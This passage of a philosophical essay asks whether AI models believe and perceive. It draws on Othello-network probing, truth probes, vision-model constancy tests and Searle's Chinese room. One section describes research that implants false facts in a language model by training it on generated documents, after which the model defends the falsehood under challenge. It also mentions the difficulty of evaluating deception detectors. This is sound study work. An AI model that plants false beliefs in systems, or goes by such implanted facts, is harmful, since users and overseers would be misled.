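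Smolin and Wilder's method could test whether personas also have their own beliefs about such facts. A researcher could ask the assistant and Aura the sixteen questions in otherwise identical conversations. If the number inferred from one persona's answers predicted both personas' decisions equally well, there would be no reason to think they had separate beliefs about the patient.

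## Looking for beliefs inside a network trained on Othello

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers alone, and Cappelen and Dever think we can recognise a chatbot's beliefs without looking inside it. Representationalists have to look inside, because they think a belief is an inner state. Such states are hard to find in a large language model, which may represent almost anything, so it is easier to start with a small network trained only on a board game.

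### A map of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To work out which moves are legal, one therefore needs to know the current colour of the discs as well as which squares have been played.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and nothing in its starting weights indicated that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network trained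 without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information off a network's inner activity. They gave the network a list of moves, copied the activations from one of its layers, and passed these numbers to a probe, which never saw the moves themselves. The probe had to output whether each square was black, white or empty. On new positions, the best probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% when attached to an untrained network, so the trained network, rather than the probe, must have done most of the computation that turns moves into a board position.

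This probe was itself a small neural network. A simpler, linear probe, which only multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds them up, was wrong about more than 20% of squares. It had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes trained with those labels were right more than 99% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found the layout of the board in seven kinds of language model trained on the game.

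### Changing the map

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. A dentist can estimate a woman's age from her teeth, but the woman doesn't check her teeth when someone asks her age. Similarly, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the Othello network's activations might preserve only the list of moves, and that a probe that had learned the rules in its own training could work out the board from that list.

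Li and colleagues therefore altered the map. Suppose the probe classifies square E6 as white. They changed the activations in small steps, each raising the probability that the probe assigned to black. This resembles training, but it changes the activations instead of the weights. They then let the network continue its calculation, repeating the change at each later layer because those layers also receive information from unaltered activations. If the network uses the map, its moves should now be legal with a black disc on E6, even though the list of moves it received still implies a white one.

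The network's choices changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues counted an error for each illegal move among the network's top choices and each legal move missing from them. In 1,000 positions, the original choices had an average of 2.68 errors when judged by the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised which moves go with such boards, because it had never processed a game that led to one. The intervention is better evidence than the probe because it shows that the map affects what the network does.

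### Local rules and incoherent maps

The network doesn't seem to apply the rules of Othello in the general form we would use to explain them. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that earlier researchers had found in the network. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, this unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Singh and colleagues searched for more such rules and found that, for 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer, a short list of conditions accounted for over 70% of the variation in the unit's activity.

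They also switched off the units for particular patterns of discs that make a move legal. A move to H3, for example, may be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. For squares away from the centre, switching off the units for one pattern cut the move's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of the cases where a different pattern did. So the network uses many local rules to cover what a person would say in one sentence. The many cases where the probability fell less suggest that it also has other mechanisms.

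However, the network still has a single map of the board, even though it uses many local rules. The rules in the early layers mostly help to build the map, and those in later layers use it to find legal moves.

The evidence for an inner map is weaker in a network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. They had only about 140,000 of these games, and expert players don't move at random. The network's top choice of move was illegal about 5% of the time, and the best probe misread about 9% of squares. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network treated identical positions the same way when different sequences of moves had led to them. It usually did not, and might accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same position. When they replaced some of its moves with other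 legal ones, it soon produced invalid games, while the network trained on random games still produced valid games almost every time.

The championship network can continue games like those it was trained on, but it has no single record of the position that reliably determines its choices. Larger models can have the same fault. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4, now an old model, solved every seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer, but did badly on tests of whether it had a coherent model of the seating.

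Even the better Othello network has limits. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the network gave to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top choice, and found that the total rose to about 7% near the end of a game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that when Othello networks extrapolated from a small amount of new information, they tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the full board, as one would expect of networks trained only to predict moves.

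### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) hold that a state is more like a belief the better it satisfies four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They hold that none of these is enough by itself.

A state is accurate if it is mostly right about subjects on which we would expect the system to have true beliefs. If beliefs were not mostly right about these subjects, they could not help explain why the system succeeds. The map in the network trained on random games is clearly accurate. But many other properties correlate with truth, so a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may instead be detecting which sentences are easy to confirm online, or which ones most Westerners accept.

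A coherent set of beliefs is consistent, stays the same when claims are reworded, and extends to logical combinations of those claims. If a state represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. The Othello map is consistent in that the network mostly makes the same choices in a given position, whichever sequence of moves led to it. But nobody has shown that the map can represent anything like "either C4 or D4 is white", which a human player can easily believe.

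Uniformity requires that we can read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for our convenience, since a system could track the truth in a piecemeal way that is hard for us to decode. The Othello network meets the requirement almost automatically because it has only one subject.

The last condition is that the system uses the state as one uses a belief. The interventions show that the network uses its map, but only to pick legal moves. A player who believes that E6 is white can also plan a trap, count who is ahead, or object when her opponent quietly turns the disc over. The network does none of this, and it wasn't trained to win. So it seems literally true that the network represents E6 as white, though philosophers disagree about what gives such a state its content. But saying that the network believes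 E6 is white goes further than the evidence, because it can do so little with the information.

### Probes that look for truth

A language model uses its information in far more ways than a network trained on Othello does. Researchers have tried to find out whether it also has an inner state that marks sentences as true or false. They typically give the model many true and false statements, record its activations at the end of each one, and train a probe to separate the two groups.

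Early probes of this kind were right more than 80% of the time on statements without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative statements misclassified nearly every negated statement in some early layers. They may have been detecting whether "Paris" and "capital of France" go together, which they also do in "Paris is not the capital of France". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well.

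*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked some well-known results by Marks and Tegmark by comparing their probes with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. One probe, trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another, was right only 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion weights and 55% in one with 70 billion. The wording-only classifier scored 0%, presumably because the wording that goes with truth in the first set goes with falsehood in the second. Training on both kinds of statement removed this shortcut. The probes then correctly classified 97% of statements about what Spanish words mean in English, a subject they had not been trained on, while the wording-only classifier was right about half the time.

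A badly trained probe can miss a state that tracks truth, so the failures of early probes don't show that language models lack one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later probe that correctly classified 94% of plain truths and lies, using activations from the twelfth layer of a small Llama model. In later layers, a simple probe separated truths from lies less well. So when a model gives a wrong answer, it may still have processed the information needed for the right one.

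In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) ran the most complete test so far, applying all four conditions to language models. Large models did well on accuracy. Probes trained on varied data could read truth across subjects, and pushing the activations along a direction found by a probe reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. They conclude that the results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

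The strength of the evidence on use depends on which of the model's outputs change when we alter its internal state. If we push the state for "Paris is in France" towards falsehood and the model then answers "false" when asked about that sentence, we may have altered only how it labels sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better test, in which a model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper, because a belief about umbrellas ought to affect advice about the rain even if nobody asks whether the sentence is true.

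Some researchers use "belief" in a different, technical sense. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a "belief state" is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of a process that generates a sequence. If a machine secretly switches between two biased coins, for example, the belief state after each toss is the probability, for each coin, that it is now in use. Linear probes could read such probabilities off the activity of ordinary language models, which is good evidence that the models track things they aren't shown. But a model with a belief state needn't believe anything in the everyday sense.

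### Representations and attitudes

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust inner representations, whichever theory of representation one prefers. They consider five requirements. The states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from some kind of selection. Othello provides their main evidence for the first two. They also illustrate the second with a language example, in which changing a model's inner state for "these" from plural to singular should make it more likely to continue "I ate these" with "apple" than with "apples". For structure, they cite a study in which GPT-3, a model trained only on text, received examples linking names of reddish colours to the numbers computers use for them, and could then work out numbers for blues. They count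 training as selection because it keeps the weights that reduce error.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act, which most accounts of belief also require. Coding agents now make plans, test their work and retry when something fails, and it is natural to say one believes the bug is in a certain file. But a user sets the agent's goal, the agent often starts the next session with no memory of the last, and a small change in wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One of their replies is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits the view that the believer is the virtual instance.

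In 2025 Chalmers proposed that researchers try to describe a network by its attitudes to propositions, such as what it believes, wants or considers likely, and ideally keep a running log of them. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. Finding content is not enough for this, because a probe that detects "the bridge is closed" does not show whether the network believes it or only supposes it for the sake of argument. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* treats a state's connection to action as one of the features that make it a belief. On that view, identifying a network's beliefs also requires studying what it does.

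### Teaching a model something false

One way to tell belief from supposition or recitation is to give a model a false fact and see how far the model relies on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 facts. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, a language model wrote thousands of textbook passages, news articles and other documents that presupposed it. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried asserting the falsehood in the prompt and editing the weights directly to replace one answer with another.

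They first tested whether the models used the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. A model that had learned the wrong temperature for cakes might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. Models trained on documents and models given the false fact in their prompt usually gave answers that fitted it. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one answer but not the answers that follow from it.

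The researchers then challenged the models by telling them they had been trained on something false and should answer according to what they really believed, asking them to find the error in a passage, and having a second model argue against them for four turns. Models with the false fact in their prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. More time to reason made little difference. One model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

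Resisting an argument is weak evidence of belief by itself, since arguing with a loudspeaker doesn't change its announcement either. Resistance is stronger evidence when the model also applies the fact to ovens and budgets, which a loudspeaker cannot do. A believer should also change its mind when the evidence is good enough, so a model that never did would be less like a believer, or at least like a very stubborn one.

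Finally, Slocum and colleagues examined the models' inner activity with an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge. It mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same when the falsehood was only in the prompt, where the model would soon abandon it. The probe apparently detects what a model is treating as true at the moment, including what it merely supposes. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones when the model had learned them from documents.

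| Source of the false fact | Applied to distant questions | Kept when challenged | True according to an ordinary probe | Missed by the stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually | Rarely |
| Documents about a plausible recent event | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Documents that contradict basic science | Less often | Often not | Less often | No |

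If the stricter probes flag a claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected that. A person can also remember that she learned a fact from an odd source and still believe it.

The clearest case of a model using a claim without believing it comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained a model on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance. Under this law, doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the force instead of a quarter. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but when they showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. Similarly, a student can correctly solve an exercise set in an imaginary universe without believing its premises.

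Later work has found other cases that fall between belief and pretence. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models learned from documents to accept whatever facts appeared in a special part of the prompt. They held to these facts better than ordinary models do, but still abandoned them when someone kept disagreeing. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the strength of a single belief from its stability among the model's other beliefs. This distinction fits the gravity case well, because a model can state the cubic law confidently while the rest of what it has learned about physics conflicts with it.

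A sceptic might say that even the model with the wrong temperature for cakes is playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that implanting a fact doesn't remove this worry, because we check whether the implanting worked by the same methods we would use for any other belief. That is true, but some of those methods are designed to make a model drop a part. An actor who plays a baker will give the normal temperature if we stop the play and ask her seriously, and she will use it in her own kitchen. If a model gives 450°F when asked what it really believes, and writes it into the program for an oven, the hypothesis that it is only acting makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that it believes what it says. The representational account also requires that one inner state produce both the answer and the program, which the probes have not yet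 shown.

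## A vision model shown one object in changing light and at changing distance

The model that learned the wrong temperature for cakes got it from text. People also form beliefs by looking, and engineers often say that machines see things, such as a dog in a photograph. A sensor under a road responds to passing lorries, but hardly anyone would say it sees them. If a vision model literally sees, we should be able to say what it does that the sensor does not.

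The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a sensory state represents something in the world, and so can be right or wrong about it, if and only if it exercises a perceptual constancy, the ability to register an object's property as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, illustrate the problem he wanted to solve with a man hunting for scorpions. He sees what looks like one under a rock, but it is plastic. Then he sits on a real one and feels a sharp pain. His visual experience was inaccurate, whereas a pain is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

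### What constancy has to overcome

A 2-metre post fills about 11.4 degrees of our view from 10 metres away and about 5.7 degrees from 20. A 4-metre post 40 metres away also fills about 5.7 degrees. A system that responded only to the angle would treat the first post as shrinking as it backed away, and at 20 metres would confuse it with the taller post at 40. A system with size constancy also uses cues to distance, so it can respond to the post's actual height.

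Frogs can judge an insect's size at different distances. Experiments showed that they usually ignore large, distant objects that cast small spots on the retina, and snap at small, close objects that cast large ones. Scientists had previously thought that frogs snapped at any small dark spot moving across the retina.

Light causes a similar problem. A dark surface that reflects 20% of the light falling on it sends 20 units to the eye when the light is 100 units strong. A pale surface that reflects 80% also sends 20 units when the light is 25 units strong. Suppose a sheet of paper that reflects 80% lies next to each surface. The paper sends 80 units in the strong light, four times as much as the dark surface, and 20 units in the weak light, the same as the pale surface. A visual system can therefore tell the surfaces apart by comparing each with its neighbour, if the two are in the same light.

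Burge thinks that visual systems depend on regularities of this kind without knowing them or reasoning from them. When a regularity fails, the system makes a mistake. For example, if a hidden lamp raises the light on the dark surface alone to 400 units, the surface reflects 80 units, as much as paper does in light of 100 units, so it may look just as pale.

### White balance, shivering and lukewarm water

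Digital cameras do something similar. A simple method of white balance assumes that the colours in a scene average to grey, so the camera divides each colour by its average across the picture. Suppose a lamp gives off twice as much red light as blue, and a white sheet of paper sends the camera 160 units of red and 80 of blue. If the picture averages 100 units of red and 50 of blue, the camera gets 1.6 for both and records the paper as white. It can get the same result in daylight from quite different input. It can also go wrong in the way Burge describes. If an orange wall fills the picture, the colours don't average to grey, and the camera makes the wall look greyer than it is.

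Yet nobody thinks the camera sees the paper. According to Adams and Maher, Burge requires a perceptual state to have a biologically evolved function, which the camera's state lacks. But this requirement would rule out every machine, even one whose vision was otherwise exactly like ours, and it isn't obvious why evolution should matter more than training. Burge says in an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), that the relevant causal relations to the environment can lie in an individual's learning history as well as in evolution, which might leave some room for a trained network.

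Burge has better reasons to exclude the camera. He holds that perception attributes properties to particular things, whereas white balance adjusts the whole picture without picking out the paper. In Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Ian Phillips explains that Burge also thinks a perception typically belongs to an individual because its content is available to whatever coordinates the individual's actions. A robot that used the corrected picture to pick ripe tomatoes under any lamp might meet both conditions. On this view, constancy alone isn't enough for perception, because, as with the thermostat, it also matters what the rest of the system does with the information.

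Adams and Maher argue that constancy doesn't even separate representing from merely responding. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped, and an animal can shiver when it hasn't. Burge counts shivering as a mere response because it concerns the animal's own state, while size constancy concerns an object in the world. Adams and Maher ask why that should matter, since both can go wrong. They have a point, but constancy is still good evidence of what a state is about. Without constancy, we could equally well say that the frog responds to the fly or to the spot on its retina, and constancy rules out the spot.

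Adams and Maher's second objection is that a constancy mechanism can't correct itself. Something outside it has to correct its mistakes, just as somebody has to shut a window that should be shut. They conclude that the mechanism represents things only in a derived sense. This seems to ask too much of perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who have measured them, yet those people still see the lines. Adams and Maher allow that constancies may be accurate or inaccurate when they belong to a suitable larger system, and a person who can measure the lines seems to be such a system.

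The criterion may also exclude too much. If we hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. Our sense of temperature shows no constancy here, yet it seems to tell us something about the water, and at least one of the two sensations is wrong. Burge could reply that each hand registers only a change in its own skin, and that the mistake lies in our judgment about the water. But this will convince only those who already accept his criterion. Vision has many constancies, so testing for them is a reasonable way to find out whether a model sees.

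### Testing models for constancy

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 vision-language models, which are language models that also take images or video as input. In one task, a model is shown photographs of a bridge at night and in daylight and asked whether the bridge's actual colour has changed. Other tasks covered size at different distances and shape from different angles.

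On average, the models were right about shape 72% of the time, colour 59% and size 58%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 91.1%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with 87.7%. GPT-4o scored 84.3%.

The study used part of a larger benchmark on which researchers had tested people, though it didn't test people itself. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that people scored 90.7% on perceptual constancy, compared with 87.8% for o1, 85.3% for the same Qwen model and 81.2% for GPT-4o, all of which are now old models.

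The best models did almost as well as people, but questions like the one about the bridge are a poor test of seeing. A model could answer correctly without comparing the colours, because people seldom repaint a bridge between two photographs. Li, Gao and colleagues checked for such shortcuts in 45 questions about constancy and other abilities. They altered each picture so that the same question had the opposite answer. People did about equally well on both versions, but almost none of the models did.

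In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with optical illusions. In one, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one of them and small circles surround the other. Models often answer that the two are equal, but many give the same answer when one circle is larger and people can easily tell. Across 27 illusions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% on the classic pictures to 4.5% on the altered ones. When the researchers removed the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles, its accuracy fell less, from 96.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5 apparently recognised the illusions and gave the textbook answer. Other models failed for different reasons. Some Qwen models struggled even without the illusion, which suggests that they had trouble processing the picture.

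Models have less to recall in a newer test, *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026), which used computer-generated pictures of smooth, bumpy and ridged objects in different materials. In the simplest task, a model had to decide which of two objects was made of the same material as a third, although either the light or the shape had changed. General knowledge is little help because a ball's ridges don't indicate what it is made of.

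People chose correctly 80.2% of the time. The best of the 12 models, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 77.0%, while two older models did no better than chance. When the light changed, Qwen did slightly better than people, scoring 79.9% to their 77.3%. When the shape changed, it did clearly worse, scoring 74.1% to their 83.1%. All 12 models had publicly available weights, so the strongest current models may do better.

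These results are fairly good evidence that Qwen has some constancy for materials, especially when the light changes. Like human constancy, Qwen's is imperfect. When two objects had identical material properties but stood in different light, people reported that one looked glossier 62.8% of the time. Adams and Maher complain that Burge neglects such incomplete constancy. If his criterion required perfect constancy, people would not meet it either.

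### Seeing by different features

A model can do well on these tests without seeing as people do. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) made this point about the networks of their day. Many researchers called those networks the best models of human vision because the networks predicted people's errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues replied that a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work differently. They recommended experiments that change one feature of a picture at a time, and argued that the networks could explain almost none of what psychologists had discovered from such experiments.

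The best-known difference between people and standard vision models is in how they use shape and texture. People nearly always call a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin a cat. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people go by shape about 95% of the time in such tests, whereas standard networks such as ResNet-50 go by texture 70% to 80% of the time.

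Later work has complicated this comparison. *Visual Anagrams* points out that removing texture from the background makes a network seem to rely more on shape, although the object's shape stays the same. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the older conclusion and notes that newer kinds of model use shape more as people do. Training also affects how much a network relies on shape. For *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), researchers trained a network on images that imitated how children's eyesight develops. Its reliance on shape was close to people's, and closer than that of any other model they tested.

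Many models now recognise shapes more accurately than people but make different mistakes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human participants, but only four of those 34 matched people's errors as closely as people match one another's. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the four.

None of this shows that a model fails to see, since someone who recognises her neighbour by his coat still sees him. A model fails to perceive a property if its response doesn't depend on that property, as when GPT-5 gives the same answer whether or not the circles are equal. If the response depends on the property but is often wrong, the model perceives it badly, as Qwen may do with materials on unfamiliar shapes. A model that is reliable but uses different features than we do, or makes different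 mistakes, perceives the property differently.

Even a complete failure may be limited to one kind of picture. People often miss a repeated "the" in a familiar proverb, but we don't conclude that they can't see words. Excluding the illusions, GPT-5 was right about nearly all the unaltered pictures and about half of the altered ones, so its answers depended at least partly on what the pictures showed.

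Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, set a stricter standard for seeing an object. They compare a network that tells cats from dogs by local details, such as fur, to someone who touches a closed box to find out whether it contains water or ice, and who can be right without looking inside. They trained networks to distinguish a closed square from one with one wrong pixel in its outline, against a background of random black and white dots. Once the pictures were large enough, the networks did no better than chance. This is a real limitation, but a person who can see a cat might also miss one wrong pixel in a large field of dots.

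### Judgement, movement and consciousness

Ned Block distinguishes perception from judgement by its form. According to a review of his book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, he holds that perception is picture-like and involves neither concepts nor anything structured like a sentence, while thought typically involves both. One sign of perception is adaptation, as when we watch a waterfall for a minute and the rocks beside it then seem to drift upwards.

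A vision-language model has one part that turns a picture into lists of numbers and another that produces text. On Block's account, we should look for perception in the first part, because the model's answer about the bridge may reflect judgement more than perception. Athreya and Malladi found some evidence that the two parts can differ. In the smaller, publicly available models, the answers reflected little of how the first part grouped colours and shapes.

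A model with fixed weights cannot adapt to a single still picture. A robot with a video feed could, but a camera that adjusts its exposure also adapts, so adaptation alone would be weak evidence of perception. *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, another review of Block's book, leaves open whether his signs of perception apply to artificial systems.

On enactive views of perception, such as Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's, seeing depends on a practical grasp of how things would look if we moved. A model trained only on still images has never moved, so on these views it doesn't see, however well it answers questions.

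A robot that moves its camera could acquire this grasp. Suppose a post fills 5.7 degrees of the robot's view. The post could be 2 metres tall and 20 metres away, or 4 metres tall and 40 metres away. If the robot rolls 10 metres closer, a 2-metre post will fill 11.4 degrees and a 4-metre post only 7.6, so the robot can find out the height and distance that the first image left open. A security camera that a motor swings back and forth also moves, but it doesn't use its movements to find anything out.

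The enactive condition is too strong if it requires movement during perception, because people can recognise a picture shown too briefly for them to move their eyes. Its defenders can reply that these people rely on skills they gained by exploring earlier. But it is unclear why those skills must come from movement rather than from training on many views of the same things.

Another advantage of the robot is that the post is in front of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in his summary of Burge's book that perceiving an object also requires a suitable causal relation to it. A model given a photograph is causally related to the post only through whoever took the picture, and the ridged balls in the materials test never existed outside a computer. "The model sees a metal ball" could therefore be true only in the sense in which a person sees a metal ball in a picture.

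Other philosophers think perception must involve conscious experience. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* defends the importance of consciousness against Burge, who holds that much of perception is unconscious. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their view but can still identify objects there. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, counts this as perception without awareness. Phillips argues that the evidence for unconscious perception is inadequate.

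If perception has to be conscious, constancy tests can't show that the model or the robot sees, even if the robot can move its camera. If perception doesn't have to be conscious, a robot literally sees a ripe tomato when it recognises the tomato in any light, reaches for it, and moves its camera for a better view when a leaf is in the way. The case that a model perceives is weaker if it receives only still images, but the best of these models already seem to perceive some properties of what is in a picture.

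## Searle's robot and a copy with no past

Searle would deny that any robot sees a tomato, however reliably it finds and picks one. He discussed robots in the same 1980 paper as McCarthy's thermostat, and argued that no machine can understand, believe or see anything just because it runs the right program. His argument doesn't depend on how good a robot's cameras or hands are.

### The room and the robot

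Searle criticized a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. Its supporters claimed that it literally understood the story.

To test this claim, Searle imagines himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out when others come in, and he identifies every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program does, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes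 that running a program is not enough for understanding.

An obvious reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a system inside a person might understand something that the person doesn't. According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, the philosopher Ned Block thinks that the man understands English and also, without being aware of it, implements a second system that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the only evidence for the second system's understanding is its good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the question at issue. He is right that this reply doesn't prove that anything in the room understands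 Chinese, but he can't rule that out by showing that the man doesn't.

The robot reply gives the program a body. If the computer sits inside a robot, receives pictures from a camera and moves the robot's arms and legs, its symbol for hamburgers has some connection to hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He then puts the room inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He still only matches shapes, and Searle says that the robot has no mental states at all.

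The concession matters only to those who think that a program alone is enough, since someone who thinks that belief requires the right connections to the world can accept it. The rest of Searle's answer again infers what the robot doesn't know from what the man doesn't know. The same kind of inference fails for a woman who sees the hamburger even though no cell in her brain knows that its signals come from her eyes.

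Searle's reply that the man could memorise the system is also weaker in the robot case. To contain the whole robot, the man would have to use its camera and limbs as his own eyes and limbs. He would then see a hamburger whenever a certain symbol came up, and would soon work out what the symbol meant. Searle could say that the man would manage this only because he already understands things in English. Even so, the example would no longer describe someone who contains the whole system but understands none of its symbols.

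Searle admits that if a robot behaved like a person over a large range of situations, we would find it irresistible to attribute mental states to it. He thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We continue to attribute mental states to apes and dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. His case against the robot therefore depends on his view that minds require the causal powers of brains. He allows that Martians might have the same powers in a different material, just as another chemical might do the work of chlorophyll in photosynthesis. But while we can explain what photosynthesis produces and test for it, Searle doesn't identify the powers that produce understanding in a way that would let us test a robot for them.

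### Two dogs

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that computers lack something essential, and in *Machines and the Mental* (1985) he tried to identify it. Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* sets out Dretske's argument before criticising it. Dretske describes a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. The smell puts the dog into an inner state that occurs only when marijuana is nearby, so the state means that marijuana is present, much as smoke means fire. The state also causes the wagging, but Dretske denies that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase, because "it isn't this content that wags the tail". When Dretske himself smells marijuana and wags his finger as a signal, he does so because of what his inner state means. He thinks the same difference separates machines from the people who use them.

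Dretske thinks a meaning can be a cause even though it is abstract, just as the difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball is abstract but still tips a balance. A ringing doorbell means that someone is at the door because the two regularly go together, and people who have encountered this regularity respond to the bell differently from people who have not.

Beckermann replies that people don't respond to meanings directly either. Someone who did would shout "Fire!" at every sign that means there is a fire, including a sentence in a language she had never learned. He describes a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. One day the owner decides to ring it only when it is raining. The bell now means that it is raining, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. A person would make the same mistake if nobody had told her about the change.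 Both respond to the meaning they have come to associate with the bell.

Beckermann also argues that Hasso has learned more than a fixed response. If the kitchen door is shut, Hasso may jump out of a window and come back in through the garden door. If he is already in the kitchen, he may just turn round, and if he isn't hungry, he may go on dozing. We can explain this by supposing that the bell makes him believe there is food in the kitchen. Beckermann sees no obstacle in principle to building a machine that does the same. It would need a state that perception normally produces only when there is food in the kitchen, and it would have to learn to enter that state when the bell rings.

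Beckermann is right that a sign's current meaning doesn't directly cause anyone's behavior. But Dretske could still appeal to its past meaning. Hasso would not have learned to run to the kitchen if the bell had never come with food, so what the bell used to mean helps explain why he runs now. This doesn't distinguish people from dogs, and it needn't distinguish them from machines. If engineers trained a network on bells and food, we could explain its response in the same way.

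### A vending machine in Panama

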